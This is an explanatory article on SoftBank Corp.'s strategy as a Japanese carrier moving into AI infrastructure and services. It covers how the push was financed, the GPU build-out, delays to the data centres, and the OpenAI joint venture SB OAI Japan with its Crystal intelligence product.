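# SoftBank Corp.'s move into AI: history and strategy of the Japanese carrier

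## What is SoftBank Corp., and why did it turn to AI in 2023?

SoftBank Corp. is a Japanese telecommunications company and one of the country's large mobile operators. It has been listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange since December 2018. Since May 2023 its president, Junichi Miyakawa, has been trying to turn it into a supplier of computing power, data centres and AI services. At a trade fair in Barcelona in March 2026, the company announced that it was changing from a traditional carrier into an "AI infrastructure provider".

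SoftBank Corp., the carrier, is easily confused with its parent, SoftBank Group, a separately listed investment company run by Masayoshi Son that holds stakes in OpenAI and the chip designer Arm. When Miyakawa took over the carrier in April 2021, Capacity Media ran the headline *The Son also sets as SoftBank appoints new leadership*, although Son was giving up only the carrier's chairmanship and still runs SoftBank Group.

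### The carrier and its parent

SoftBank Corp. reported revenue of ¥7,038.7 billion for FY2025 (April 2025 to March 2026) and has about 58,000 employees. Its Consumer segment sells mobile, broadband and electricity contracts to households and had 32 million smartphone subscribers in March 2026. Its Enterprise segment sells phone lines, cloud services and security to businesses, and its customers include 92% of listed companies with sales of ¥100 billion or more. Two other large businesses, LY Corporation and PayPay, operate under their own names. LY Corporation runs the Yahoo! JAPAN portal and the messaging app LINE, and PayPay is a payment app with 73 million registered users.

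SoftBank Corp. controls LY Corporation and PayPay but owns only part of each. SoftBank Corp. and the South Korean internet firm NAVER each own half of the holding company that has 62.4% of LY Corporation's votes. SoftBank Corp. and its subsidiaries hold 62.2% of PayPay's votes but only 40.8% of the economic interest. Much of the two companies' profit therefore belongs to other investors, so the most useful profit figure for SoftBank Corp. is net income attributable to its own shareholders.

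SoftBank Group holds 40.06% of the carrier's votes through a wholly owned subsidiary, according to SoftBank Corp.'s *Matters Concerning Controlling Shareholder, etc* (2026), and licenses the SoftBank brand to it. Son sits on the carrier's board as "Board Director, Founder". Independent outside directors have held seven of the 13 seats since the shareholders' meeting of June 2026, and they have a separate forum for vetting deals in which the interests of the parent and minority shareholders might conflict. The forum did not meet in FY2025, and the company reported no significant transactions with its parent for that year.

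Under the official division of roles, SoftBank Group invests around the world and SoftBank Corp. operates businesses in Japan. Son told shareholders at SoftBank Corp.'s 37th annual general meeting in June 2023 that the carrier made up about 15% of what SoftBank Group owned, and that most of the rest was AI companies abroad, according to the transcript, *第37回定時株主総会* (2023). He argued that Japan led the world in almost no field of technology, so somebody had to bring the technology in, and the natural partner was the company that already had the users. Miyakawa told the same meeting that firms in the parent's portfolio tend to approach the carrier first when they enter Japan. That summer, an investor asked whether SoftBank Group's Vision Fund, its vehicle for technology investments, would help with the carrier's own generative AI. SoftBank Corp. answered in its *Q&A at Earnings Investor Briefing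 for Q1 FY2023* that it expected no direct support for the development work.

Miyakawa's background was in networks. He founded an ADSL broadband business in Nagoya and, as he told SoftBank Corp.'s news site in 2021, once had to raise ¥500 million every two months to keep it running. Son recruited him in 2002. He became chief technology officer in 2006, spent two years at the American carrier Sprint from 2014, and then returned to the technology post in Tokyo. Asked on his first day as president what he would focus on, he answered, "In a word, AI." His plans in 2021 were still modest. He spoke mainly of software to run office buildings, self-driving vehicles with Toyota, and the digitisation of companies and local governments, and did not mention data centres or language models.

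### Cheaper phone plans

Japan's carriers cut their mobile prices in the spring of 2021, as Miyakawa took over. He expected the cuts to cost SoftBank Corp. a total of about ¥200 billion in revenue from FY2021 to FY2023. Monthly revenue per mobile customer fell by ¥220 in FY2022, and the finance team expected a further drop of ¥170 in FY2023, according to SoftBank Corp.'s *Q&A at Earnings Investor Briefing for FY2022* (2023).

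Profit in the Consumer segment fell 28%, from ¥639.5 billion in FY2021 to ¥462.4 billion in FY2022, according to SoftBank Corp.'s *Integrated Report 2023* (2023). Mobile service revenue fell by only 6% that year, or roughly ¥100 billion, so the price cuts cannot explain the whole ¥177 billion drop in profit. The company blames the cuts "and other factors". Electricity was probably one of them, since Miyakawa told shareholders that the annual power bill had risen from about ¥50 billion before the pandemic to more than ¥70 billion.

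FY2022 nevertheless looked like a record year for the company as a whole. SoftBank Corp. met all its published targets, and operating income rose 10% to ¥1,060.2 billion. But ¥294.8 billion of that was an accounting gain from revaluing its existing stake in PayPay when it took control of the business. Without the gain, operating income fell by a fifth to ¥765.3 billion, and net income fell from ¥517.1 billion to ¥336.1 billion. The core business was earning much less than when the company set its targets.

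Since FY2017, SoftBank Corp. had followed a strategy it calls "Beyond Carrier", which means keeping the phone business growing while adding businesses outside telecoms. Yahoo! JAPAN, LINE, the fashion retailer ZOZO and PayPay all joined the group as part of this strategy. By FY2022, Miyakawa said, 78% of sales came from outside consumer mobile service, up from 72% two years earlier. The Enterprise segment's profit rose from ¥76.3 billion in FY2018 to ¥135.1 billion in FY2022. Its fastest-growing part was "solutions", the cloud, security and software services that the company sells on top of its lines. SoftBank Corp. would later add AI to this business, which already had a sales force and a list of large customers.

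### The vision of May 2023

On 10 May 2023 Miyakawa presented a three-year plan and a vision for the company in 2030. The aim for 2030 was to become a company that provides "Next-generation Social Infrastructure essential for development of digital society" (SoftBank Corp., *Summary of Earnings Results Briefing for FY2022*, 2023).

The reasoning behind the phrase starts with the data AI generates as it spreads into factories, vehicles and household services. Processing that data takes computing power and electricity. SoftBank Corp. estimated the demand for both by extending the trend in material from an April 2022 meeting of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. It expressed computing demand in units of Fugaku, Japan's best-known supercomputer, and power demand in large thermal power stations.

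| Year | Computing demand (Fugaku systems) | Power demand (large thermal plants) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 14 | 2.2 |
| 2030 | 185 | 28 |
| 2040 | 2,380 | 360 |
| 2050 | 30,000 | 4,500 |

Miyakawa told shareholders that Japan would need 7.5 times its present generating capacity to run 4,500 plants' worth of computers. A thirty-year extrapolation like this is unreliable, especially from a company that hopes to sell the capacity, but SoftBank's argument for relocating computing requires only that demand keeps growing. Japan's data centres cluster around Tokyo and Osaka, where further growth would strain the local grids and raise the risk of blackouts. Much of the country's new renewable power is being built in other regions, so the company proposed moving computing closer to it.

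The design has three tiers. SoftBank would build large sites, called "Core Brains", in Hokkaido, Tokyo, Osaka and Kyushu to handle the heaviest computing, including generative AI and eventually quantum computing. Smaller "Regional Brains" would be spread across the country. Small server sites close to users would serve robots, drones and self-driving cars, which need faster responses than a distant data centre could provide. Software would run all the sites in parallel as if they were a single data centre, so that if an earthquake knocked out one region, others could take over its work.

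As a carrier, SoftBank Corp. could use the lowest tier to run its mobile network. It was working with the American chip company Nvidia on what it calls AI-RAN, a mobile network whose base stations run on AI chips. Neighbouring stations would coordinate, for example to concentrate signal around a theatre as the audience leaves, and could use spare capacity to run generative AI when phone traffic was low. Miyakawa conceded that AI-RAN suits cities better than the countryside, where base stations are often more than ten kilometres apart, too far to coordinate.

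The company's summary of the May briefing presents AI mainly as the reason Japan will need more computing and electricity. The integrated report, published that autumn, adds a product, a cloud service through which businesses could pay to use generative AI functions instead of building their own systems. This service is the last of the three building blocks, after the data centres and the software that connects them, and it does not appear in any of the segment targets for FY2025.

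Those targets were part of a medium-term plan for FY2023 to FY2025 with the theme "Rebuild business foundations". Miyakawa promised operating income of ¥970 billion in FY2025, roughly the level before the price cuts hit, and net income of ¥535 billion. (SoftBank Corp.'s English news page (2023) misprints the net income target as 535 million.) The net income target would be a record, but less than 1% above the FY2022 figure, which included the PayPay gain. From the underlying ¥336.1 billion, it meant growth of 17% a year. One questioner in SoftBank Corp.'s *Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for FY2022* (2023) called it "underwhelming" and wondered whether the carrier was holding back on investment out of consideration for its parent. Management replied that it made its decisions independently and that the plan showed its resolve to recover from the price cuts.

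Another questioner asked whether the planned capital spending of about ¥330 billion a year included data centres for the new infrastructure. The company replied that it already had data centres in Tokyo and Osaka and did not expect to invest much in more of them during the plan. Its timetable gave FY2021 and FY2022 to research, and FY2023 to FY2025 to restoring profits and making the technology ready for sale. The infrastructure itself would come between FY2026 and FY2030. In May 2023, the turn to AI was a plan for the second half of the decade, and the company had committed very little money to it.

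### Models of its own, and other people's

Generative AI moved faster than that timetable. ChatGPT was about six months old at the time of Miyakawa's May briefing. At the shareholders' meeting on 20 June, he described a team, set up jointly with the parent company of LINE and Yahoo! JAPAN, that would build generative AI in-house. On 4 August he introduced the result, a wholly owned subsidiary called SB Intuitions, which had started full operation three days earlier. It would develop large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, specialised in Japanese. The company had also bought its first cluster of Nvidia chips to train them on, for about ¥20 billion.

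Miyakawa's case for a Japanese model rested on training data. He argued that the leading developers are foreign and train mainly on English and other non-Japanese text, so their models take on the ways of thinking in that text. A model trained on Japanese text should handle Japanese business customs better and, he suggested in the *Q1 2023 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), the particular language of public offices and medicine. In an undated interview with SoftBank Group, he added that Japan already ran a deficit of about ¥6 trillion in digital services, which would widen as people came to rely on foreign AI. In August he offered no test results showing that foreign models did badly in Japanese, and SB Intuitions, only days into its work, had no model to compare them with.

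Miyakawa gave three reasons why a phone company should build the model. SoftBank had a computing cluster he called the largest in Japan, engineers from around the group who had worked on such models before, and tens of millions of people who already used the group's apps. The engineering experience was scattered, though. LINE had been developing its own model family, HyperCLOVA, and when a reporter asked what would become of it, Miyakawa left the matter to LINE. Training would take up 2024 and a commercial service would follow, according to SoftBank Corp.'s *Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for Q1 FY2023* (2023).

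In the meantime, the company would sell other companies' AI products. Miyakawa announced an alliance with Microsoft's Japanese arm to offer its office assistant Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Since May, the carrier had also been selling a starter package for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. He called the approach a "multi-generative AI system", in which SoftBank Corp. picks whichever model suits the customer, whether from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google or SB Intuitions. SoftBank Corp.'s *Summary of Earnings Results Briefing for Q1 FY2023* (2023) presents the homegrown and partners' models side by side, but in June Miyakawa had ranked them more openly. After telling shareholders about the in-house team, he said that the *honmei*, the favourite in a race, was the use of the major foreign systems. This was a sensible position for a company with thousands of salespeople and no finished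 model, and it let the AI business start before SB Intuitions had succeeded.

At the same June meeting, Miyakawa said SoftBank Corp. was to become the company that makes the most skilful use of generative AI in Japan. He repeated the goal a few months later in his message to investors, describing "the company that uses generative AI best in Japan" (Miyakawa, in *Become an indispensable "piece" of society*). He wanted to do with generative AI what the carrier had done with the iPhone, the iPad and cloud software, which it used in its own offices before selling them to business customers with advice from experience. All staff got access to a secure generative AI service in May 2023, and a group-wide contest for ideas on how to use such tools drew more than 52,000 entries in ten days.

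### "Two more years until the Singularity"

By October the tone was much more urgent. Miyakawa opened SoftBank World, the company's annual event for business customers, with a speech on what he called the Fourth Industrial Revolution. SoftBank Corp.'s English report of the speech (2023) has the heading "two more years until the Singularity". Miyakawa said that forecasts had put the Singularity, the point at which artificial intelligence surpasses human intelligence, in 2045, but that it might now arrive in 2025 because graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs, had overtaken conventional processors. Hardware that reached this point could then move the world towards artificial general intelligence, machines that learn and apply what they learn by themselves.

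Miyakawa's two-year estimate for the singularity came from a view about chips, and he hedged it with "may". He was also not very consistent in how he used the word. In May the company had called generative AI the start of the singularity, and that autumn he wrote in his message to investors that he felt it "has finally arrived". His estimate is hard to treat as a forecast because he placed the singularity both in the present and two years ahead within the same season. He told the customers in the hall that they had to choose between leading and standing on the sidelines, which in practice meant they should stop waiting.

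Miyakawa also gave an estimate in the speech that had more bearing on the business. He said that by 2030, processing all the data would take the equivalent of 3,800 Fugaku systems and 580 large thermal power plants. Both figures are about twenty times those in the integrated report. He had warned shareholders in June that the rapid growth of generative AI would probably push demand above the published curve, which was based on material from before ChatGPT, but the account of the speech does not include his method for reaching the new estimate. He proposed the same remedy as in May, renewable power and data centres spread across the regions, but he now expected Japan to need more computing in 2030 than the company's report still showed for 2040.

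## What did it commit to spend on AI up to March 2026, and who paid?

By Miyakawa's speech in October 2023, SoftBank Corp. had spent about ¥20 billion on AI hardware, all of it for its first Nvidia cluster. Over the next two and a half years it committed about ¥150 billion more to chips and paid about ¥100 billion for a former factory to turn into a data centre. It raised most of the money by selling a new kind of share. The economy ministry, METI, offered to cover more than a quarter of the cost of the chips, and ordinary shareholders received no dividend increase.

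The first cluster was a DGX SuperPOD, Nvidia's ready-made design for an AI supercomputer, with more than 2,000 GPUs. SoftBank Corp. (2023) reported in August 2023 that it expected METI to reimburse ¥5.3 billion of the cost. The cluster started up that September with a capacity of 0.7 exaflops (one exaflop is 10¹⁸ calculations a second), and SB Intuitions began training on it immediately. SoftBank Corp. (2023) promised to deliver a large Japanese model in 2024, but later moved the deadline to March 2025.

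### Shares that work like bonds

To pay for the cluster and what followed, SoftBank Corp. used a security new to the Tokyo exchange. Two weeks after Miyakawa presented the May 2023 plan, the board proposed "bond-type class shares", and in June shareholders authorised up to five series of them. SoftBank Corp.'s *Notice Regarding Issuance of Series 1 Bond-Type Class Shares* (2023) sets out the terms. Holders receive a fixed dividend for about five years and a floating one after that. The company must pay this dividend before any dividend on ordinary shares and make up any payment it misses. Holders never receive more than the set rate, cannot vote, and cannot convert the shares into ordinary ones. After five years the company may buy the shares back for cash, but in principle it must replace them with at least as much new capital.

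All the money counts as equity in the accounts, though the company expected rating agencies to count only half. The company could still strengthen its balance sheet without diluting anyone's votes. Issuing ordinary shares would have reduced SoftBank Group's stake of about 40% unless the parent had also put in money.

The first series raised ¥120 billion and started trading on 2 November 2023, with a dividend of 2.5%. It was the first listing of its kind in Japan, and BusinessLIVE (2023) reported strong demand from retail and institutional investors. Only part of the money was for AI. SoftBank Corp.'s *Notice Regarding Determination of Annual Dividend Rate* (2023) allocated ¥20 billion to computing infrastructure and allowed the rest to go to other growth investments or to base stations and network equipment.

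The second series was larger and more closely tied to AI. It raised ¥200 billion, started trading on 4 October 2024 and pays an annual dividend of 3.2%. According to SoftBank Corp.'s *Notice Regarding Determination of Annual Dividend Rate* (2024), the company intended to spend the net proceeds of ¥194.4 billion by March 2027 on data centres at Tomakomai and Sakai and on other parts of its next-generation social infrastructure.

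At these fixed rates, the two series cost ¥9.4 billion a year. From FY2029 the first series pays the one-year Japanese government bond yield plus 3.182 percentage points, and from FY2030 the second pays the same yield plus 2.96 points. The cheap fixed rates therefore end at about the time the company wants its infrastructure finished.

Kazuhiko Fujihara, then the finance chief, argued to investors in May 2024 that bond-type shares suited data centres, which take a long time to earn back what they cost (SoftBank Corp., *Main Q&A at Earnings Investor Briefing for FY2023*, 2024). These shares have no repayment date, whereas a loan falls due even if the data centre is not yet full of customers.

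### The bargain of May 2024

By then the core business was recovering faster than planned. Operating income for FY2023 was ¥876.1 billion, up 14% from the year before, excluding the PayPay gain, and mobile revenue had returned to growth a year early. Management calculated that the business could earn more than ¥930 billion in FY2024 and more than ¥1 trillion in FY2025, when the target was ¥970 billion. It kept that target and put the expected surplus into generative AI and other growth investments, according to SoftBank Corp.'s *Summary of Earnings Results Briefing for FY2023* (2024). In *CEO Message*, Miyakawa acknowledged that the company could have raised the target instead.

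The surplus paid for running costs of about ¥30 billion a year in FY2024 and FY2025, including the cost of hiring engineers. Miyakawa announced a separate investment of about ¥150 billion in Nvidia H100 and newer B200 GPUs, which did not cover staff. It was meant to multiply the company's computing capacity by 37, enough to build a model with one trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. SoftBank Corp. (2024) said bond-type shares would finance the investment.

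The next day METI's minister announced a subsidy of up to ¥42.1 billion, which cut the company's own share to about ¥110 billion. He gave economic security and industrial competitiveness as the reasons, and said the plan would provide computing "that can be accessed by a wide variety of AI developers", according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Saito (Excerpt)* (2024). When the company installed new chips in October 2024 and July 2025, it said each time that its subsidiary SB Intuitions would use them first, and that it also planned to offer the capacity to other companies and research institutions.

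One questioner at the May briefing doubted that ¥150 billion was enough to build a major new business for a company with operating income of around ¥1 trillion. Management agreed that it would have to spend more if it only wanted to rent out computing, but said it aimed to sell a Japanese model and applications built on it, for which engineers would matter more than hardware (SoftBank Corp., in *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for FY2023* (2024)). Yet Miyakawa wrote that demand was strong enough to recoup the investment from rental alone. Renting out GPUs and training models compete to some extent, since SoftBank can't rent out a GPU while SB Intuitions is using it for training.

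A year later, in May 2025, the company formally raised its profit target to ¥1 trillion. It said it had already passed the old target of ¥970 billion a year early, with operating income of ¥989.0 billion in FY2024. But the segment figures in SoftBank Corp.'s *Summary of Earnings Results Briefing for FY2024* (2025) show that this included a valuation gain of ¥43.2 billion on businesses the company no longer controlled. Without the gain, operating income was about ¥946 billion, which was still well above the ¥900 billion forecast after AI costs but short of the old target.

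### Kept out of the capital budget

Capital spending in the Consumer and Enterprise segments stayed within the planned ¥330 billion a year, averaging ¥325.3 billion over the three years, according to SoftBank Corp.'s *Summary of Earnings Results Briefing for FY2025* (2026). The end of the main 5G build-out helped keep spending within the plan. Miyakawa said in May 2024 that 5G investment had "run its course", Mobile World Live reported.

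The limit did not necessarily cover the whole AI programme, however. An investor asked that month about the data centres at Ikoma and Tomakomai and the Nvidia chips for smaller sites near users, and suggested they might cost close to ¥100 billion in total. Fujihara replied that Ikoma was inside the budget, but that Tomakomai and the smaller sites could stay outside it if they were likely to bring in revenue from beyond telecoms.

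The company's preferred measure of cash flow, "primary free cash flow", works in a similar way. It takes the cash left after investment, excluding LY Corporation and PayPay, and adds back spending on "long-term growth investments". These include AI computing infrastructure, AI data centres and Cubic Telecom, an Irish company that connects cars to mobile networks. In FY2023, adjusted free cash flow was ¥532.8 billion. Adding back ¥67.5 billion for Cubic Telecom and ¥7.3 billion for generative AI, including the SuperPOD, gives just over ¥607 billion.

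On this measure, SoftBank Corp. generated ¥603.3 billion in FY2024 and ¥633.6 billion in FY2025. These figures are a fair guide to how much the established business can earn to support dividends and new projects. They don't measure the cash left after AI spending, and they exclude lease repayments, which were ¥128.7 billion in FY2024.

### Chips on time, buildings late

The GPUs arrived in four batches, each from a newer Nvidia generation or system than the last.

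| Date | GPUs added | Total GPUs | Total exaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | over 2,000 (Ampere) | over 2,000 | 0.7 |
| October 2024 | about 4,000 (Hopper) | about 6,000 | 4.7 |
| July 2025 | over 4,000 (Blackwell) | over 10,000 | 13.7 |
| December 2025 | 1,224 (Blackwell) | over 11,000 | about 17 (estimate) |

In October 2024 SoftBank Corp. (2024) set a goal of about 10,000 GPUs by FY2025, and SoftBank Corp. (2025) announced that it had passed that number in July 2025, eight months early. It was further from the 37-fold increase in capacity, to 25.7 exaflops, for which it had given no date. According to SoftBank Corp. (2025), the system that started in December 2025 should add 10.6 exaflops once it has more than 4,000 GPUs. Its first 1,224 GPUs therefore probably added about 3 exaflops, which would bring the total to roughly 24 times the original capacity.

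The December system was also a change of plan. In February 2025, when the company owned 6,000 GPUs, Miyakawa said it had no near-term plans to buy more than the 10,000 already intended. In November he put the number of GPUs at about 10,000 and conceded that this was small by American standards (SoftBank Corp., *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for Q2 FY2025*, 2025).

Work on the data centres went more slowly. In November 2023, the company announced a site in Tomakomai, Hokkaido, that would run entirely on renewable energy and eventually draw 300 megawatts. SoftBank Corp. reported that it broke ground on the 700,000-square-metre site on 15 April 2025 and planned to open a first phase of 50 megawatts in FY2026, after the end of the three-year plan.

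The data centre at Sakai, near Osaka, was supposed to be quick to build because the electronics maker Sharp had a liquid-crystal panel plant there with buildings, power supply and cooling already in place. Miyakawa estimated that a new data centre would take at least three to four years, and more likely five or six because of Japan's labour shortage. In June 2024 SoftBank Corp. and Sharp signed a memorandum of understanding for a data centre with a capacity of more than 150 megawatts, later rising to more than 400. SoftBank Corp. (2024) expected to start construction that autumn and reach full operation in 2025.

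SoftBank Corp. did not buy the land and buildings until March 2025, for about ¥100 billion, so the original timetable was already unrealistic. That month the newspaper Nikkei reported that operations were expected to start in 2026, according to *SoftBank, OpenAI to build AI data centre in Japan, Nikkei reports* (Tanishk, 2025). By May 2026 the company expected to finish in FY2027, about two years late, according to the data-centre directory Baxtel (*SoftBank*). The rival carrier KDDI agreed in April 2025 to buy land and buildings at the same plant, and planned to open its own data centre there by March 2026 (KDDI, 2025).

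In February 2025 Miyakawa said the company had secured 300 megawatts of power at Tomakomai and planned to secure up to 250 at Sakai, well below the 400 in its earlier long-term plan for the site. He did not expect the two sites to need much money, because Sakai would reuse existing buildings and Tomakomai would add containers as demand grew instead of building large permanent halls (SoftBank Corp., in *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for Q3 FY2024* (2025)).

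A month later, Nikkei reported that investment in Sakai could approach ¥1 trillion. The two accounts may differ mainly on who would buy the chips. Miyakawa had suggested that if OpenAI wanted a data centre in Japan, SoftBank Corp. would provide the land, buildings and electricity, while Stargate, the data-centre venture of OpenAI and SoftBank Group, would supply the GPUs. Most of the cost would then not fall on the carrier.

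### The dividend and the results

SoftBank Corp. paid ordinary shareholders the same dividend in all three years of the plan, ¥8.6 a share after adjusting for a stock split, so inflation made it worth a little less each year. Asked at the May 2025 results briefing what it would take to increase shareholder returns, Miyakawa said he had previously thought that holding a dividend flat during inflation was close to cutting it. He now expected that putting AI investment first would do more for the company's value in the medium to long term. He would consider higher returns if profits beat expectations, and the next plan might include dividend increases and share buybacks, according to SoftBank Corp.'s *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for FY2024* (2025).

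In reply, he asked shareholders to wait for a return he could not yet quantify. At the same briefing, he said the company had not worked out a detailed breakdown of the ¥100 billion it was setting aside for upfront investment in FY2025. The chips probably used less of the money available for dividends, since the company had raised funds for them from other investors, but running costs did reduce the profit available to ordinary shareholders. The first dividend increase, to ¥8.8 per share, is due for FY2026.

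Meanwhile the company beat all its main financial targets for FY2025.

| | Target, May 2023 | Forecast, May 2025 | Result, FY2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | ¥6,500 billion | ¥6,700 billion | ¥7,038.7 billion |
| Operating income | ¥970 billion | ¥1,000 billion | ¥1,042.6 billion |
| Net income | ¥535 billion | ¥540 billion | ¥550.8 billion |

Operating income was ¥42.6 billion above the May 2025 forecast, mostly because the company lost ¥62.6 billion, rather than the forecast ¥100 billion, on "other" activities and growth investments, the line that includes early AI costs. The result also included one-off gains from taking control of two businesses in Asia.

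AI contributed little to the recovery. The Consumer and Financial segments, mainly phone contracts and PayPay, produced more than four-fifths of the growth in operating income between FY2023 and FY2025. In November 2025 Miyakawa still aimed for the GPU clusters and data centres to start contributing to results the following fiscal year.

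## How did the strategy change during 2025?

During 2025 SoftBank Corp. obtained the exclusive right to sell an OpenAI service in Japan, narrowed the role of its own language models, and started renting out GPUs that it had previously kept for internal use. Miyakawa explained these changes in answers at the February, May and November results briefings, and some of his answers changed between briefings.

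### Crystal intelligence

On 3 February 2025 Son and Miyakawa appeared before Japanese business leaders in Tokyo with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Rene Haas, who runs Arm. They announced an "Advanced Enterprise AI" named Cristal intelligence and a joint venture to sell it, SoftBank Corp. (2025) reported. (The company later changed the spelling to Crystal.) The service would connect OpenAI's technology to each customer's own systems and data.

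A week later Miyakawa promised an autonomous AI "on a whole different level" from earlier generative AI, according to SoftBank Corp.'s record of the February briefing. He said the joint venture would work much like a distributor, but SoftBank Corp. had concentrated on getting exclusive rights. Those rights covered only Crystal intelligence and only Japan, though the partners were discussing other countries. In May a questioner pointed out that NTT DATA, the IT services company of the rival NTT group, had become a distributor of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's standard product for businesses. Miyakawa replied that he was developing a more advanced agent and that sales of the standard version would not affect it.

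The value of the exclusive right therefore depends entirely on how much more Crystal intelligence can do than what NTT DATA's customers can already buy. Over the year, SoftBank Corp. described the product in increasingly ordinary terms, and the dates changed.

| | February 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | An autonomous AI beyond any earlier generative AI | OpenAI's latest products, packaged with installation and support |
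| Joint venture | To start within six months | Started on 5 November |
| Staff | About 1,000, from several group companies | A sales organisation of about 1,000 within a year, depending on growth |
| First customers | Within FY2025 (by March 2026) | During 2026 |

The venture, by then renamed SB OAI Japan, started about three months late. In its launch announcement, SoftBank Corp. (2025) described Crystal intelligence as a "packaged enterprise AI solution". The carrier was running an early prototype internally, but was still tuning it and preparing the server connections. Miyakawa mentioned automatic workflow generation as one likely function. He expected the venture to make its money by consulting on deployment, one company at a time, and to avoid a loss from its first fiscal year onward. This work is closer to systems integration than to distribution, and it can grow only as fast as the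 venture finds skilled people. In February, Miyakawa had said the venture would start with large companies because OpenAI's staff were also in short supply.

In February 2026 the partners tied the service to Frontier, a platform OpenAI had announced the day before. Frontier connects AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to a company's data and business software. According to SoftBank Corp.'s *Leveraging OpenAI's Enterprise AI Platform "Frontier"* (2026), SB OAI Japan would add sets of agents for particular business processes and "forward deployed engineers", who work with the customer's staff from design to daily operation. SoftBank Corp. was still testing Frontier internally, and the customer launch was still set for "within 2026".

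The first part to reach paying customers seems to have been much narrower. On 16 June 2026, SoftBank Corp., its parent and the joint venture announced Patching as a Service, which uses OpenAI's models to look for security holes in a customer's systems and helps the customer plan repairs (SoftBank Corp., 2026). SoftBank Corp. had already tried the method on its own systems. A month later, it extended the offer to 3,000 eligible companies and described support through to installing the patches (SoftBank Corp., 2026).

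Miyakawa said in August that paid work had begun and that the company was prioritising patching as a step towards Crystal intelligence. He would not discuss customers, terms or the likely size of the business, according to SoftBank Corp.'s *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for Q1 FY2026* (2026). In May, the finance team had told investors that the new medium-term plan treated Crystal intelligence "relatively conservatively" and that the full contribution from AI services would start in FY2027, according to SoftBank Corp.'s *Main Q&A at Earnings Investor Briefing for FY2025* (2026).

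### Who pays OpenAI?

SoftBank Group pledged in February 2025 to spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products across its companies, including the carrier, as TelecomTV reported in *Japan's SoftBank provides AI strategy update*. That was about ¥450 billion, equal to more than four-fifths of SoftBank Corp.'s net income for FY2025, so the carrier's share could matter a great deal to its shareholders.

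Miyakawa gave no figure when asked how much SoftBank Corp. would pay. He said the carrier would pay by use, would earn a return on the spending, and had "everything to gain and nothing to lose". According to SoftBank Corp.'s *Main Q&A at Earnings Investor Briefing for Q2 FY2025* (2025), the finance team said in November that costs would rise and fall with the company's outcomes from Crystal intelligence and would not reduce profits. The team declined to give details because the product was still in development.

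SoftBank Corp. has not disclosed its share of the $3 billion, what it has paid so far, or how it measures the outcomes that determine the price. The recipient is also unclear. In February the companies were discussing whether the money should go to the joint venture. In November a questioner asked about payments from SoftBank Corp. to SoftBank Group, and Miyakawa said only that the basis had not changed.

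A price linked to results limits the carrier's risk if the terms are as management describes them. But the benefits of office software are hard to measure, and the carrier's parent, SoftBank Group, has a large interest in the seller, OpenAI. By November 2026 the parent had invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI for about 13% of the company, according to Singh in *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) shows that it borrowed the whole $10 billion instalment it paid that July. Higher sales at OpenAI support the value of that stake, which belongs to the parent, not the carrier. If SoftBank Corp. overpaid, its other shareholders would bear about 60% of the cost and get none of the parent's gain. There is no sign that it has overpaid, but outsiders cannot check without the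 figures.

The joint venture's ownership also limits what those shareholders can earn. OpenAI owns half of SB OAI Japan. A holding company owns the other half, and SoftBank Corp. has 51% of that company and SoftBank Group 49%. If they share profits in line with ownership, ¥50 of every ¥100 in profit would belong to OpenAI, ¥25.50 to SoftBank Corp. and ¥24.50 to SoftBank Group.

SoftBank Corp. treats the venture, SB OAI Japan, as a subsidiary, so its operating income includes all of the venture's operating profit, but its net income includes only about a quarter of the venture's after-tax profit. The finance team expects net income to grow more slowly than operating income, partly because other shareholders hold large stakes in SB OAI Japan, LY Corporation and PayPay. The directors' forum that vets conflicts of interest with the parent company did not meet in FY2025, the year the venture started,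 although the companies had announced the deal in the previous fiscal year.

### The 2.5 million agents

Miyakawa planned to show that Crystal intelligence worked for his own staff before selling it, as the company had done with the iPhone. The main measure of progress inside the company is its own count of what employees have built. In November 2025, SoftBank Corp. said the group had created about 2.5 million "custom GPTs", versions of ChatGPT that a user sets up for a particular task. Two months later, Miyakawa wrote in *CEO New Year's Message* (2026) that employees had made "more than 2.5 million AI agents".

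He was probably counting custom GPTs as agents. "Agent" usually means a program that works through several steps by itself, while a custom GPT may be no more than a chatbot with saved instructions. If the carrier's roughly 58,000 employees had made all of them, each would have made about 43, more than most people could use regularly.

The number of tools employees made is decent evidence that the company got its workforce to try AI on a large scale. But it doesn't show how many of those tools they still use, how much time they save or whether the work is better. Those are the outcomes that matter if OpenAI's fee really depends on results.

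### A smaller job for the homegrown models

The OpenAI deal raised questions about the future of SB Intuitions, the subsidiary that builds SoftBank Corp.'s Japanese language models. At the February briefing, someone who had expected the company to develop its own models asked whether OpenAI would now become the focus. Miyakawa answered that the company had a "multi-model strategy" of offering several LLMs to suit different customers. He said it would keep building its own models and could learn a great deal from OpenAI in doing so.

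Miyakawa had described much the same policy in 2023, when he already regarded the big foreign systems as the favourites. In February 2025 he still had not explained which model should do which work. He did so in November, in answer to a question about Sarashina mini, the first commercial model from SB Intuitions. According to SoftBank Corp.'s record of the briefing, tasks that need "academic-level intelligence" would go to general-purpose models such as OpenAI's, while specific business tasks such as answering call-centre enquiries could go to models like Sarashina mini.

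The split makes commercial sense because a call centre handles the same kinds of question repeatedly, and a smaller model is usually cheaper to run. But it weakens Miyakawa's original case for training a model on Japanese text, because the foreign models now handle the hard work, including in Japanese. Cheap models for routine jobs also face plenty of competition. In February Miyakawa had praised the Chinese developer DeepSeek for training with AI-generated data, which he thought could lower development costs. He said his company would adopt DeepSeek's strengths, but competitors can do so too.

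The plans for Sarashina mini also narrowed. In May Miyakawa intended to offer it to consumers and businesses, first as a chat service and later with functions such as video generation. In November he announced an API, which lets business customers' software use the model. SoftBank Corp. (2025) gave 28 November as the service's starting date.

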